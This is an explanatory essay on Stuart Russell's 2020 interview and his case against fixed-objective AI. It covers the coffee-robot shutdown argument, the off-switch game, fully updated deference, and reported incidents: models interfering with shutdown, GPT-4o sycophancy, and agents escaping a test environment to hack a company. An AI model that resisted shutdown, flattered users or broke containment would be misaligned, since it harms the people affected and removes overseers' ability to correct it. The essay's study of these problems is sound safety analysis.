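# Stuart Russell's 2020 interview with 80,000 Hours on the case for AI risk and the arguments against it

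## The interview, the book and the standard model of AI

Stuart Russell is a British computer scientist and a professor at the University of California, Berkeley. He and Peter Norvig wrote *Artificial Intelligence*, the field's leading textbook, first published in 1995 and used at more than 1,500 universities. He also founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a Berkeley research group that studies how to keep AI systems beneficial to people. His book for general readers, *Human Compatible*, came out in October 2019. It argues that his own field builds machines on a mistaken principle, and that the mistake becomes more dangerous as the machines become more capable. In June 2020 the 80,000 Hours Podcast, which covers pressing world problems and careers that might help with them, released a nearly two-hour interview in which Robert Wiblin questioned Russell about the book and objections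 to its argument.

### The book

Russell and Norvig ended the first edition of their textbook with a section called "What If We Do Succeed?", which mentioned good and bad outcomes and came to no firm conclusion. By 2013 Russell thought the question was possibly the most important one facing humanity. In a talk at a London art museum that November, he named five candidates for the biggest event in humanity's future, including extinction, a cure for ageing and a visit from a superior alien civilisation. He chose superintelligent AI, meaning AI that exceeds human ability across nearly all kinds of decision-making.

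Russell expects the benefits of such AI to be enormous, and he estimated their value in *If We Succeed* (Russell 2022). If AI could give everyone on Earth the living standard of someone at the 88th percentile in the United States, world output would rise from $76 trillion a year to about $750 trillion. At a discount rate of 5 percent, the extra $674 trillion a year is worth about $13.5 quadrillion today (674 trillion divided by 0.05). Russell thinks the momentum behind AI research looks unstoppable with potential gains this large, so he asks what happens if the research succeeds.

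Part of his answer is what he calls the gorilla problem. The gorilla and human lineages split about seven million years ago, and gorillas now have essentially no control over their own future because a more intelligent species, humans, controls it. Russell asks whether humans could keep control of their own future in a world with machines much more intelligent than they are. People in this debate use "existential risk" to mean the risk of permanently losing that control or of human extinction.

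Most reviewers liked the book. Ian Sample in *The Guardian* called it the most important book on AI that year. The objectors doubted its premise. David Leslie, in *Nature*, did not think Russell had shown that a second intelligent species would ever arrive, and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, in *The New York Times*, doubted that a machine could have general intelligence without common sense and social judgment.

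### The interview

Russell made his case in several places in the spring of 2020. CHAI's *Stuart Russell's Recent Media Appearances* (2020) lists the annual Turing Lecture, which he gave on 26 May, and a podcast discussion with the psychologist Steven Pinker, who expects AI to stay safe. That discussion came out on 15 June, and Wiblin recommended it to his listeners.

Wiblin had only two hours with Russell and did not want to spend them on the book's basic thesis, so he explained it himself in a recorded introduction that fills the first 19 minutes of the episode. According to the transcript, 80,000 Hours' *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe*, he worked from a summary that Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student at CHAI, had written for his *Alignment Newsletter*. The introduction is therefore a third-hand account of Russell's argument, and part of the wording changed in the retelling.

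The conversation opens with how people misread the book, then goes through Russell's three principles for machines that are uncertain about what people want. Along the way it digresses into the moral standing of machines and animals, and into what he calls enfeeblement, in which people lose their skills and independence once machines do all the work. Wiblin turns to the objections about 48 minutes in and spends half an hour on them. The rest of the interview covers policy and career advice.

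### What the standard model is

The gorilla comparison proves little by itself, since gorillas did not design humans. Russell and Norvig point out in their textbook that people do design AI systems, so if the systems ended up in control, the cause would be a failure of design. To complete his argument, Russell has to say what that failure is, and he suggests it is the standard model.

An objective is what engineers build or train a machine to achieve, such as a goal to reach or a quantity to maximise or minimise. Russell defines the standard model of AI as designing systems "to optimize a fixed, known objective". This practice rests on a definition of intelligence under which a machine is intelligent "to the extent that its actions can be expected to achieve ...". The machine finds the best way to achieve the objective people have chosen, and nothing in its design treats that objective as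 open to doubt.

Wiblin's introduction has "explicitly stated objectives" at this point, where Shah and the book have only "objectives". The difference is small, but it blurs the distinction between intelligence in general and the standard model of AI. Russell applies the same definition of intelligence to humans, whose objectives nobody wrote down. AI differs in that someone else supplies the objective. In slides from September 2020, Russell described the standard model as machines that optimise "an exogenously specified objective".

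Russell traces the idea to Aristotle, who held that we deliberate about means and take the end as given. In the seventeenth century Antoine Arnauld added uncertainty: a person should choose the action with the highest expected value, which is the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Daniel Bernoulli replaced money with utility, an internal measure of how much an outcome is worth to someone. In the twentieth century John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences meet certain consistency conditions acts as if maximising expected utility. One condition is that a person who prefers A to B and B to C must prefer A to C. Early AI researchers needed a notion of intelligence and adopted this one.

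Reinforcement learning shows the pattern most clearly. It is a way of training a machine by trial and error, in which the engineers write a reward function, a rule that gives a number to each outcome, and the training process adjusts the machine's behaviour so that the numbers add up to as much as possible. Usually the engineers also choose a discount factor, a number a little below one that makes later rewards count for less. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives two steps from now counts as 8.1. The reward function plays the part that other fields give to a goal, a loss or a profit:

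| Field | What people supply | What the method then does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Search (route-finding, for example) | A goal and a cost for each action | Finds the cheapest sequence of actions that reaches the goal |
| Reinforcement learning | A reward function and a discount factor | Learns the behaviour with the highest expected total of discounted reward |
| Statistics | A loss function, which scores how bad each error is | Picks the prediction rule with the lowest expected loss |
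| Control theory | A cost function, typically the deviation from some desired behaviour | Chooses the control signals that keep the cost lowest |
| Economics | The utility of individuals, the welfare of a group or the profit of a firm | Finds the policy or mechanism that makes it largest |

In every row, someone settles the middle column before the right-hand one begins. 80,000 Hours remarks in its notes to the episode that this is so obvious it hardly looks like a design choice.

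For some tasks, such as chess, the choice is harmless because the objective is built in. In their textbook, Russell and Norvig use driving to show the problem that arises when it isn't. One might tell a self-driving car to reach its destination safely, but every road carries some risk, so a car that put safety strictly first would never leave the garage. Someone has to decide how much risk a given amount of progress is worth, how far the car may annoy other drivers, and how hard it may brake with a passenger inside. These are difficult to specify in advance.

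Russell calls the general difficulty the King Midas problem. Midas asked for everything he touched to turn to gold, and regretted it when his food, drink and family turned to gold too. A machine that achieved a badly chosen objective exactly as stated would put its owners in the same position.

### The textbook that taught it

Russell includes himself in the criticism. When Wiblin asked what he was working on, Russell said he had sent the fourth edition of the textbook to the publisher the day before. He and Norvig had rewritten its opening chapters to tell students that the standard model is wrong, and that a machine should pursue human preferences without being sure what they are. Russell uses "preferences" very broadly, to mean how a person would rank all the ways the future could go.

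Russell told Wiblin, however, that the technical chapters were all still "under the old model". The search algorithms assume that the programmer knows exactly what the goal is and what each step costs. The chapters on Markov decision processes, the standard mathematical description of tasks in which actions have uncertain results and earn rewards over time, assume that the reward function is known exactly.

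In print, he and Norvig judged the book slightly less harshly. They wrote that "almost all" of the technical material reflects the standard model, and pointed to four chapters with early results or open problems from the new approach. Even so, the book's first chapters reject the assumption on which most of the others rest. Russell hoped to fill the gap over the next few years. Later in the interview he gave a reason to expect this to be slow: the special cases on which standard AI makes progress came out of centuries of work on planning, probability and utility, and researchers would have to do that work again for the new model.

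### Machines that cannot question their objective

Russell told Wiblin that many reinforcement learning agents have no representation of their objective at all. He began with this point in response to the hope that a sufficiently clever machine would notice that its objective was bad.

Q-learning, one of the two methods he named, shows what he means. The agent stores an estimate of how much future reward each action will bring in each situation. After every action the training process hands it a reward, and a formula corrects the estimate:

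new estimate = old estimate + step size × (reward + discount factor × best estimate in the next situation − old estimate)

Suppose the old estimate is 2, the reward is 1 and the best estimate in the next situation is 4. With a discount factor of 0.9, the action now looks worth 1 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6. With a step size of 0.5, the estimate moves halfway there, to 3.3. The agent keeps the 3.3, but it never had the rule that produced the reward of 1. In policy search, Russell's other example, training adjusts the rule by which the agent picks its actions directly, without these estimates, but the reward function is still outside the agent.

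Such an agent has nothing to examine if its objective is wrong. Russell compared it to a chess program that plays well without knowing the rules, and so couldn't recognize an illegal move if someone showed it one. He called the objective "the constitution of the machine", which the designers have to get right at the start.

Russell seems to be correct about the mechanics, but his further claim to Wiblin that the agent is "just an optimizer of that objective" is more doubtful. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher who writes as TurnTrout, reviewed *Human Compatible* on the assumption that reward functions specify goals. He later added a correction at the top of his review calling this a misconception. In Turner's view, a reward mostly determines how strongly each piece of experience changes the system during training. If so, training produces a bundle of learned habits, which may steer the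 agent towards something that only tended to accompany reward during training.

Shah, who agreed with the book's criticism of the standard model, had a related reservation. He thought the book gave the impression that safety comes down to optimising the right objective, at least with one person and one robot. He expected other problems too, including inner alignment, the problem of whether a trained system actually pursues the objective its designers trained it on. A fixed and mistaken objective may therefore be only one of the ways a trained machine goes wrong. Inner alignment is a problem for learned systems in particular, so how much it matters depends on how people build powerful AI. Russell expected powerful AI to need several conceptual breakthroughs, while Shah could imagine it coming from learning alone.

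### What Russell is not claiming

Russell told Wiblin that people bring preconceptions to the subject and hear what they want to hear. He said Pinker cites him as someone who is not at all worried about AI. Russell does think the problem can be solved, but only if the field abandons the standard model and starts again on a different basis, and he sees no reason to assume it will.

Russell seems most exasperated when people take him to be arguing that machines will spontaneously become conscious and turn on us. Professional philosophers have read the book, talked with him for an hour or two, and still attributed this view to him. He argues nearly the opposite in *If We Succeed*, writing that the dangerous objectives will be ones "that we ourselves have inserted", and that a highly competent machine needs nothing more than those to cause a catastrophe. He regards machine consciousness as irrelevant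 to safety, though it would matter a great deal for whether machines have rights.

Russell does not think killer robots are the existential risk, though he has also campaigned against autonomous weapons. He complained to Wiblin that journalists conflate the two subjects if he mentions both within an hour. Other researchers think he wants to ban their work. Russell said he was asking for research that produces good systems, and that a law requiring his principles would be premature while nobody knew how to build machines that follow them.

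Russell also wasn't predicting that disaster was close. "I don't think it's right around the corner," he said, and he called human-level AI "a fair way off". He thought the main obstacle was missing ideas, not a lack of computing power. In his view, machines still needed a real grasp of language and common sense, and ways to build on what they had learned, organise ideas into hierarchies and decide what to think about next. His timeline was more conservative than the typical AI researcher's, and he found it strange that people called him the alarmist. His public statements have since become more urgent. In 2023 he signed an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and in January 2025 he wrote in *Newsweek* that the race to build general AI was a race towards the edge of a cliff.

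## Why a fixed objective could be dangerous

Russell's case against the standard model rests on four premises:

1. An AI system optimises the objective that people give it.
2. People cannot write down everything they care about.
3. A powerful optimiser pushes whatever they left out to an extreme, if that helps with what they put in.
4. Almost any objective gives a machine a reason to stop people from switching it off.

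The first three explain how a machine could do serious damage while working as designed. The last is Russell's answer to AI researchers who, he told 80,000 Hours, say that "we can always just switch it off".

### The coffee robot

An instrumental goal is something a machine pursues only because it helps achieve another goal. Russell's usual example is staying switched on, since a robot can't fetch the coffee if it's dead. He stated this precisely in a September 2019 Facebook thread, which Pace (2019) preserved in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, had posted an article he wrote with the neuroscientist Tony Zador. They argued that people overestimate the threat of an AI takeover by confusing intelligence with a drive to dominate.

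Russell replied with a toy Markov decision process. A robot earns reward only for fetching coffee, a human might switch it off on the way, and the robot has a button that disables the human. The best plan always includes pressing the button, although nobody gave the robot a survival instinct or a desire for power.

Suppose the coffee is worth 1 and there is a 5% chance that the human switches the robot off. Going straight for the coffee is worth 0.95 × 1 = 0.95. Disabling the human first makes the coffee certain, so that plan is worth 1. Even if the chance of a shutdown is only 0.1%, disabling the human is still worth more, at 1 against 0.999.

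The first of LeCun's five replies was that the robot has no reason to protect itself once it has delivered the coffee. That is true of this robot, because it then has nothing left to earn, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to stop the robot halfway. Some objectives also have no natural end. Another commenter, Elliot Olds, gave the example of making as much money as possible on the stock market.

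LeCun's main reply was that one would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a superintelligent machine open-ended objectives without "safeguard terms". In the coffee example, a safeguard term is a penalty for disabling the human. Any penalty above 0.05 makes the robot go straight for the coffee instead. A penalty of 0.1, for example, reduces the value of disabling the human to 0.9. LeCun compared leaving out such terms to building cars without brakes.

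He is right about the harm that the designers thought of. Zador unintentionally gave an example of one they might not think of when he argued that killing people would rarely be a robot's best plan. He said the robot could put an impenetrable force field around its off switch.

| Robot's plan | Value with no penalty | Value with a penalty of 0.1 for disabling the human |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Go straight for the coffee | 0.95 | 0.95 |
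| Disable the human first | 1 | 0.9 |
| Shield the off switch first | 1 | 1 |

With the penalty in place, the robot shields its off switch. Russell answered that a robot nobody can switch off is one of the things he is trying to avoid. The designers could penalize shielding too, but they would have to foresee the robot's next workaround and make each penalty the right size. If the chance of a shutdown rises to 20%, going straight for the coffee is worth only 0.8, and disabling the human is again the better option despite the penalty.

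Zador had a better objection. Attacking people is risky, because they may retaliate or build robots whose only job is to protect them. If an attack fails one time in ten and the robot then loses the coffee, attacking is worth 0.9 and going straight is worth 0.95, even with no penalty. A weak robot therefore does better by leaving people alone. The danger Russell describes appears only when a machine is capable enough to expect success.

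LeCun also argued that people can physically attack a machine however intelligent it is, and that a second machine built solely to neutralise the first would win if it had similar computing resources. Russell found this prospect terrifying. Yoshua Bengio, who was moderating the argument, took Russell to mean that the defensive machines would be armed and could have badly chosen objectives too. LeCun thought of them as a police force with jurisdiction only over AI.

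LeCun also argued that any competent designer would include a way to add new terms to the objective later. But a machine with a fixed objective has much the same reason to resist such a change as to resist being shut down. If someone changes the robot's objective from fetching coffee to fetching tea, it won't fetch the coffee. The following year, Russell asked Steven Pinker why an agent would go through a process that would make it fail at its present objectives. LeCun expected the problem to be manageable because people can modify a machine's firmware directly, which they can't do with humans.

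By the end of the thread, Russell and LeCun were closer than their tone suggested. LeCun accepted that nobody can predict all the consequences of a fixed set of incentives, and that objectives must therefore be changeable. He said they disagreed about the risk of accidentally building a system that is powerful enough to threaten humanity and has a bad objective nobody can modify. Bengio suspected that LeCun and Zador would be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of solving the problem, and that Russell would not.

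Alex Turner, who was then trying to prove theorems about this behaviour, thought the debate was confused. Russell had shown that one objective in one invented environment rewards disabling a human, and Zador answered by imagining other environments. Turner thought they should have chosen a single environment that resembles the real world and asked how likely seeking power is to be the best plan across the objectives a machine might plausibly have.

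Turner, Smith, Shah and colleagues (2021) proved in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* that in environments with certain symmetries, including many where an agent can be shut down, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open. This supports the "almost any objective" part of Russell's premise, but the theorems describe optimal behaviour, which training may not produce. In laboratory tests since 2025, some language models have interfered with a shutdown mechanism and carried on with their task.

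### One goal or many

In the Future of Life Institute's *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations* (2020), Pinker objected to stories in which a machine with one goal, such as curing cancer, pursues it by inducing tumours in people and experimenting on them. He called the idea of such a machine self-refuting. Engineers don't design even a car only to get from A to B as fast as possible, he argued. They also install brakes, a steering wheel, a muffler and a catalytic converter. He said a machine that ignored everything except one goal would be "self-evidently unintelligent, not superintelligent".

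Russell called the number of goals a red herring. A machine with a thousand goals still has to decide how much of one to give up for another, and once it can do that, it has a single ranking of possible futures. That ranking has to agree with the human one, and Russell thought it never would, because people list only the things they argue about, such as schools and hospitals. Nobody lists the colour of the sky, but many people would be upset if someone turned it orange with pink stripes.

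Pinker's car can show why leaving something out of an objective leads to an extreme. Suppose the objective counts speed, comfort and fuel but not noise, and removing the muffler saves a little weight, which adds 0.001 to the score. Nothing in the objective counts against removing it, so the highest-scoring car has no muffler, however small the gain. A designer who notices can add a term for noise, but the same problem then arises with the next omission.

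The argument applies only when changing something the objective leaves out would help achieve what it includes. A car's designer has no reason to repaint the sky, because that wouldn't make the car faster. Russell qualified the claim, saying it holds "under fairly general algebraic conditions". It becomes more worrying as a machine finds more ways to turn one thing into another.

Russell and Pinker also meant different things by "intelligent". Russell means skill at achieving an objective, while Pinker includes the good sense not to pursue one at any cost. Even under Pinker's definition, engineers would still have to work out how to build in that good sense. Pinker's more practical point doesn't depend on the definition. He doubted that engineers needed warning against giving a system control of the planet's infrastructure and one vague instruction. Russell invited him to write out the correct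 objective in his next paper, so that others could look for ways it would fail.

Russell's favourite laboratory example is the work of Karl Sims, who evolved simulated creatures in the 1990s. As Russell told the story to Wiblin, Sims rewarded the speed of each creature's centre of mass, hoping for something like a cheetah. Instead, he got trees a hundred miles tall that fell over, moving faster than any runner could.

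Sims's own paper, *Evolving Virtual Creatures* (1994), gives a more modest version that doesn't mention hundred-mile trees. Creatures on land could reach high speeds simply by falling over, so Sims let each body settle, without friction or muscle forces, until its centre of mass stopped sinking, and only then began to measure. His experience supports Russell's point that a sensible-looking score can easily go wrong, as well as LeCun's that a designer who is watching can easily repair one, at least in a simulation where failures did no harm.

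### What LeCun said about Facebook

Russell drew a real-world example from the Facebook thread, but later retold the exchange inaccurately. In Russell's account to Wiblin, LeCun began by denying that anyone would be "so extremely stupid as to put an incorrect objective into a powerful machine". Russell asked about click-through, the rate at which users click on what a platform shows them, and LeCun said Facebook had stopped using it. When Russell asked why, LeCun admitted it was the wrong objective. Russell told Pinker nearly the same story.

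In the thread in Pace's archive, however, LeCun's remark about stupidity concerned objectives without safeguards. The Next Web's *Why Facebook's AI guru isn't scared of killer robots* (2019) quoted it the same way at the time. LeCun himself brought up Facebook as evidence that people can correct an objective. He wrote that the company had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier and had stopped using time spent in the app about two years earlier. Russell asked why Facebook had stopped and answered his own question, "Because it was the wrong objective function." LeCun called the episode unremarkable, since companies take measures against bad side effects when they appear.

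Russell's point partly holds despite the correction, since Facebook did deploy an objective to billions of people and later abandon it. But LeCun had never denied that there would be mistakes, and he compared them to early jetliners losing their wings. It is still unclear whether such mistakes will be corrected soon enough. Russell argued that nobody could switch Facebook's system off, because it still had a fixed objective and belonged to a company with a fixed objective of its own, profit. He made the same argument about fossil-fuel companies, which began planning for global warming five decades ago and kept selling. Pinker explained this more simply, saying that people like energy and nobody has had to pay for the damage.

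### Do recommendation algorithms change people?

Russell also argues that a social media algorithm that uses reinforcement learning to maximize clicks can learn both to show people what they like and to change what they like. He says people with extreme views are easier to predict, so the algorithm may get more clicks by making its users more extreme.

Russell introduced this to Wiblin as "totally hypothetical", because he had not seen the code that Facebook or Google runs. A few minutes later he said that the algorithms had "figured out" how to turn people into a profitable stream of clicks, and that this had had a big effect on the world. Later, when discussing regulation, he proposed controlled tests with focus groups to find out whether recommendations make people's views more extreme, which suggests the question was still open.

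Liu, Hu, Savas and colleagues (2025) have since run such tests, reported in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*. They built a platform resembling YouTube, with real videos, and ran four experiments with nearly 9,000 people. Some participants got balanced recommendations and others got politically slanted ones. The slanted recommendations had little effect on opinions about policy, although the exposure was short.

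In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler, Widmer and Zhuravskaya (2026) assigned about 5,000 American X users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Moving people onto the algorithmic feed shifted some of their political opinions a few percentage points in a conservative direction, but moving people off it did not shift their opinions back. Neither change had a significant effect on hostility between supporters of the two parties.

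In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski, Jia and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension to move hostile and antidemocratic political posts up or down the feeds of 1,256 users for ten days during the 2024 election campaign. Users' feelings towards the opposing party shifted by about two points on a 100-point scale, warming when they saw fewer of these posts and cooling when they saw more.

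The order of posts can therefore change what people think, usually by a small amount over a few weeks. Small effects could still matter across billions of users and many years. None of these studies tested Russell's hypothesis that an algorithm learns to make people more extreme because extreme people are more predictable.

### Do language models optimise an objective?

The premise that AI systems optimise what people give them looks most doubtful for language models, which hardly figured in the 2019 debate. LeCun had already objected in the thread that AI systems optimise an objective during training and then carry out their task "with no regards to the objective". He later applied this point to language models, saying in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) that a pure language model produces its answer without any search or optimisation. He considers generating many answers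 and keeping the best one a very primitive form of search.

The optimising happens during training. Developers train a model to predict text, then people rate its answers and further training makes highly rated answers more likely. An incomplete objective can cause harm at that stage, whether or not the finished model is pursuing anything.

OpenAI described such a case in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). On 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that flattered users and endorsed their doubts and anger. It began to withdraw the update three days later. OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it believed the update's combined changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The update did well in standard tests and in a trial with a small number of users. Some expert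 testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update.

This was the kind of failure with many goals that Russell described to Pinker. OpenAI was combining several reward signals, and adding a reasonable one upset the balance among them. The company also corrected the problem in the way LeCun described. It noticed and reversed the change within days, and the model did nothing to prevent this.

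The incidents of 2026 are harder to interpret. In July, OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. LeCun said that such agents "are doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and that the labs had designed the containment badly (Forlini, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, 2026). Bengio wrote that agents in the recent incidents had coordinated "toward goals nobody had specified" (*Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, 2026).

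If LeCun is right, the incidents fit Russell's argument fairly well, because the agents pursued their task and gave too little weight to the security of other people's computers. Russell's first premise is false if Bengio is right, but that is not reassuring, because a system might not pursue even a perfect objective.

### LeCun and Bengio on whether AI should have goals

Bengio has concluded that the safest AI would pursue no goals in the world. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, he argued that current training inevitably produces hidden goals, and he proposed Scientist AI, a system built to model what is true and report its uncertainty honestly.

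LeCun, who has left Meta and now chairs a company called AMI Labs, recommended "the exact opposite" in a public post in February, which *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom* (2026) reprints. He agreed with Bengio that language models are intrinsically unsafe, but he thought this was because they have no objectives and merely imitate the people who wrote their training text. He wants systems that "can do nothing else but fulfilling the goals we give them", within guardrails that they cannot break. He was already arguing for this design in slides from a 2024 talk, where he called for systems that are safe "by design, not by fine-tuning".

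He has not become more worried since. In October 2026 he told Forlini that he wasn't concerned "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. *Yann LeCun: "AI Domination of Humanity Is Science Fiction"* (Park, 2026), a Korean news report, quotes him in Seoul the same month as saying that developing AI under proper safety standards is safer than building jets. He also said that developers can fine-tune language models not to give dangerous answers, which is hard to reconcile with calling them intrinsically unsafe. LeCun told Manyika that machines will eventually match humans in every domain, but that people will still be their boss.

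LeCun's design would deliberately make Russell's first premise true. Its safety would then depend on people writing guardrails that cover the force field as well as the button.

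## Machines that are uncertain about what people want

Russell's alternative is to leave the goal out and have the machine work out what people want while it helps them. *Human Compatible* gives three principles for such machines:

1. The machine's only purpose is to satisfy human preferences as fully as it can.
2. It starts out uncertain about what those preferences are.
3. Its evidence about them comes, in the end, from what people do.

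Russell told 80,000 Hours that the rule about purpose sounds too obvious to need stating, but the standard model doesn't contain it. The rule makes some others unnecessary, such as Isaac Asimov's fictional law that a robot must protect its own existence. Russell's machine would keep itself working only because, and only when, people are better off having it.

The uncertainty is supposed to make the machine safe. A machine that is unsure of its objective would take a person shouting "stop" as evidence that it has misjudged what the person wants, while one that is sure would treat the person as just an obstacle. Russell's everyday example is an airline website that asks whether a customer prefers an aisle or a window seat, which it wouldn't do if it already knew.

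### Reading purposes from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning is a way of inferring someone's goals from how they behave. Russell's example is a person who presses some buttons on a cash machine and takes the money. An observer would think the person wants cash. If the person then does the same thing again, the observer starts to wonder whether they are trying to get round the withdrawal limit. A film camera nearby would suggest that they are acting.

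A machine can reason in the same way using Bayes' rule. It multiplies the starting probability of each explanation by how likely that explanation made the observed behaviour, then rescales the results so they add up to 100%. To use invented numbers, the starting probabilities might be 99% that the person wants cash and 1% that they are acting. If 2% of ordinary customers and 80% of actors would repeat the whole performance, the probability of acting rises to 29%. If 0.1% of ordinary customers and 90% of actors have a camera pointed at them, seeing the camera then raises it to 99.7%.

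*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which Russell co-wrote, describes two flaws in having a robot watch people, learn their reward function and act on it. First, the robot would adopt the reward as its own, so learning that its owner wants coffee in the morning would make it want coffee itself. This is easy to fix by having the robot maximize the owner's reward instead. Second, the method assumes people act as if no robot were there. Someone teaching a robot to make coffee would also show it where the spare coffee is, rather than just make a cup efficiently.

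### Assistance games

Their solution was the assistance game, a mathematical model with two players, a human and a robot. It consists of:

- the possible states of the world, the actions open to each player, and the probabilities with which those actions lead to new states;
- a parameter, θ, that describes what the human wants, which the human sees and the robot doesn't;
- the robot's starting beliefs about θ, in the form of a probability for each possible value;
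- a reward that depends on the state, both players' actions and θ, and that both players receive in full;
- a discount factor for later rewards.

Because the payoff is shared, the human gains by teaching and the robot gains by learning, although nothing in the rules mentions either.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrated this with paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The human goes first and can make two items. The robot then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49, so she likes staples slightly more. Two staples are worth 1.02 to her and one of each is worth 1.00, so on her own she would make two staples. But a robot that assumes she made the items she values most learns only that θ is below 0.5. It acts on the average of the remaining possible values, 0.25, and makes 90 staples, which are worth 45.9 to her. If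 she makes one of each instead, the robot makes 50 of each, which are worth 50, so she loses 0.02 on her own items and gains 4.1 on the robot's.

Requests carry information in the same way. Someone who asks for a cup of coffee probably believes reasonably priced coffee is available nearby. A robot that finds none within a hundred miles should come back and check with the person.

### The off-switch game

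*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses a small assistance game to study when a robot would let a human switch it off. The robot is considering an action. It can act immediately (disabling the switch if necessary), shut itself down, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the human either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

Suppose the robot estimates that the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. Acting at once is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4, and shutting down is worth 0. If the human always judges correctly, she permits the action when it is good and blocks it when it is bad. Waiting for her decision is then worth 0.8 × 10 = 8, so the robot waits.

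The paper's main theorem generalises this. If the human always judges correctly, waiting is never worse than the best alternative, whatever the robot believes. It is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. The advantage is the smaller of the expected gain from the good cases and the expected loss from the bad ones. Here these are 8 and 4, so waiting is better by 4.

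The robot has to treat the human's decision as evidence about the action. If it assumed that being switched off was a random event, waiting for the human would never be better than choosing for itself.

People make mistakes. If the human judges correctly with probability q, waiting is worth 8q − 4(1 − q) = 12q − 4, which is more than 4 only if q is above 2/3. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) generalizes this to any beliefs about the action and any pattern of human error. The value of waiting is the expected gain from good actions the human permits, minus the expected loss from bad ones she permits.

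| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Act at once | Wait, human always right | Wait, human right 95% of the time | Wait, human right 60% of the time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 4 | 8 | 7.4 | 3.2 |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 9.4 | 5.9 |

Sometimes a robot should ignore its passenger. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues gave the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, which shouldn't offer the toddler a big red off switch. For adults they assumed that mistakes become rarer as more is at stake, and that the robot's beliefs about the action's value follow a bell curve. The advantage of waiting is then

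σ² × (how strongly the human's decision responds to the action's value) − |μ| × (probability that she overrules the robot)

where μ is the robot's best estimate of the value and σ² measures its uncertainty. The robot defers when it is unsure and the human's choices track what is good for her. It stops deferring when it is confident and her choices look random.

According to the paper, making robots as uncertain as possible about what people want would make them useless, because they couldn't even choose which action to propose. In the paper's simulations, the robot was most valuable when it was exactly as uncertain as the evidence justified. Extra uncertainty gave it a stronger reason to wait but made it less useful, and the loss grew with the number of actions it could choose from.

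### Deference that fades

In the bottom row of the table, the robot has learned enough to be 99% sure that the action is good. Acting is then worth 9.7, while waiting for a human who is right 95% of the time is worth about 9.4. She would now block a good action far more often than catch a bad one. With this human, the robot stops deferring once its confidence passes about 97.4%.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls this the problem of fully updated deference. A machine that defers to people because it is uncertain does so only while it expects to learn something from them. Once it has taken in all the evidence it can get, it acts on its best estimate, and people's protests no longer change that estimate, even if it is wrong. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged that the human is the only source of information in their game. A robot with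 other sources might stop deferring sooner, by disabling the switch, learning what it needs elsewhere and then deciding what to do.

One reply is that people should want a robot to defer less as it grows more confident, if its confidence is justified. When the robot is 99% confident and the true figure is also 99%, waiting leaves the human only 0.3 worse off on average than acting. But if the true figure is 80%, acting gets her 4 on average, while waiting would get her 7.4. The objection is therefore most serious for a machine that is confidently mistaken. Another reply is that preferences, in Russell's sense, cover every way the future could go, so a machine should keep meeting situations in which it is unsure and has reason to ask, though not necessarily about the things it has got wrong.

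Ryan Carey showed in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018) how such mistakes could arise. In his examples, the programmers make an error in the set of reward functions that the machine considers possible, and the machine loses its incentive to obey a shutdown command. If they let the robot believe that the action is worth either +5 or +10, nothing the human does can persuade it that the action is harmful, so it has to attribute her objection to error. Underestimating her judgment has a similar effect. At 80% confidence, a robot that thinks she is right 60% of the time acts at once, even if she is really right 95% of the time. Carey suggested making obedience to shutdown depend on one small component that engineers can verify, so that obedience would survive errors elsewhere.

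Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann raised a deeper problem in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018). Behaviour depends both on what people want and on how well they pursue it, but an observer sees only the behaviour. Someone who loses at chess may be a weak player trying to win or a strong player trying to lose. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that preferring simpler explanations isn't enough to identify what people want, because some badly wrong explanations are about as simple as the right one. In Wängberg and colleagues' model, for example, a person who makes the wrong choice 10% of the time is mathematically equivalent to a perfectly rational person who has the opposite preferences 10% of the time.

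People infer each other's goals fairly well, but they start with a lot of shared knowledge about what humans tend to want and the mistakes they tend to make. Designers could build similar assumptions into a machine, or let it learn them from books and from what people say about their own mistakes. Russell's third principle is therefore incomplete without some theory of human error, which a machine can't learn from behaviour alone.

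Problems also arise when the robot knows things that the human doesn't. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), Garber and colleagues, including Russell, found that a robot helping a perfectly rational human may then do best by avoiding shutdown, because it can foresee that she will block a safe action that looks dangerous to her. Letting the two communicate never lowers their best expected payoff, but limited communication can make the robot defer less often. This weakens the 2016 result for superintelligent machines, the case that matters most, because they would know a great deal that their overseers don't.

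### What Russell concedes

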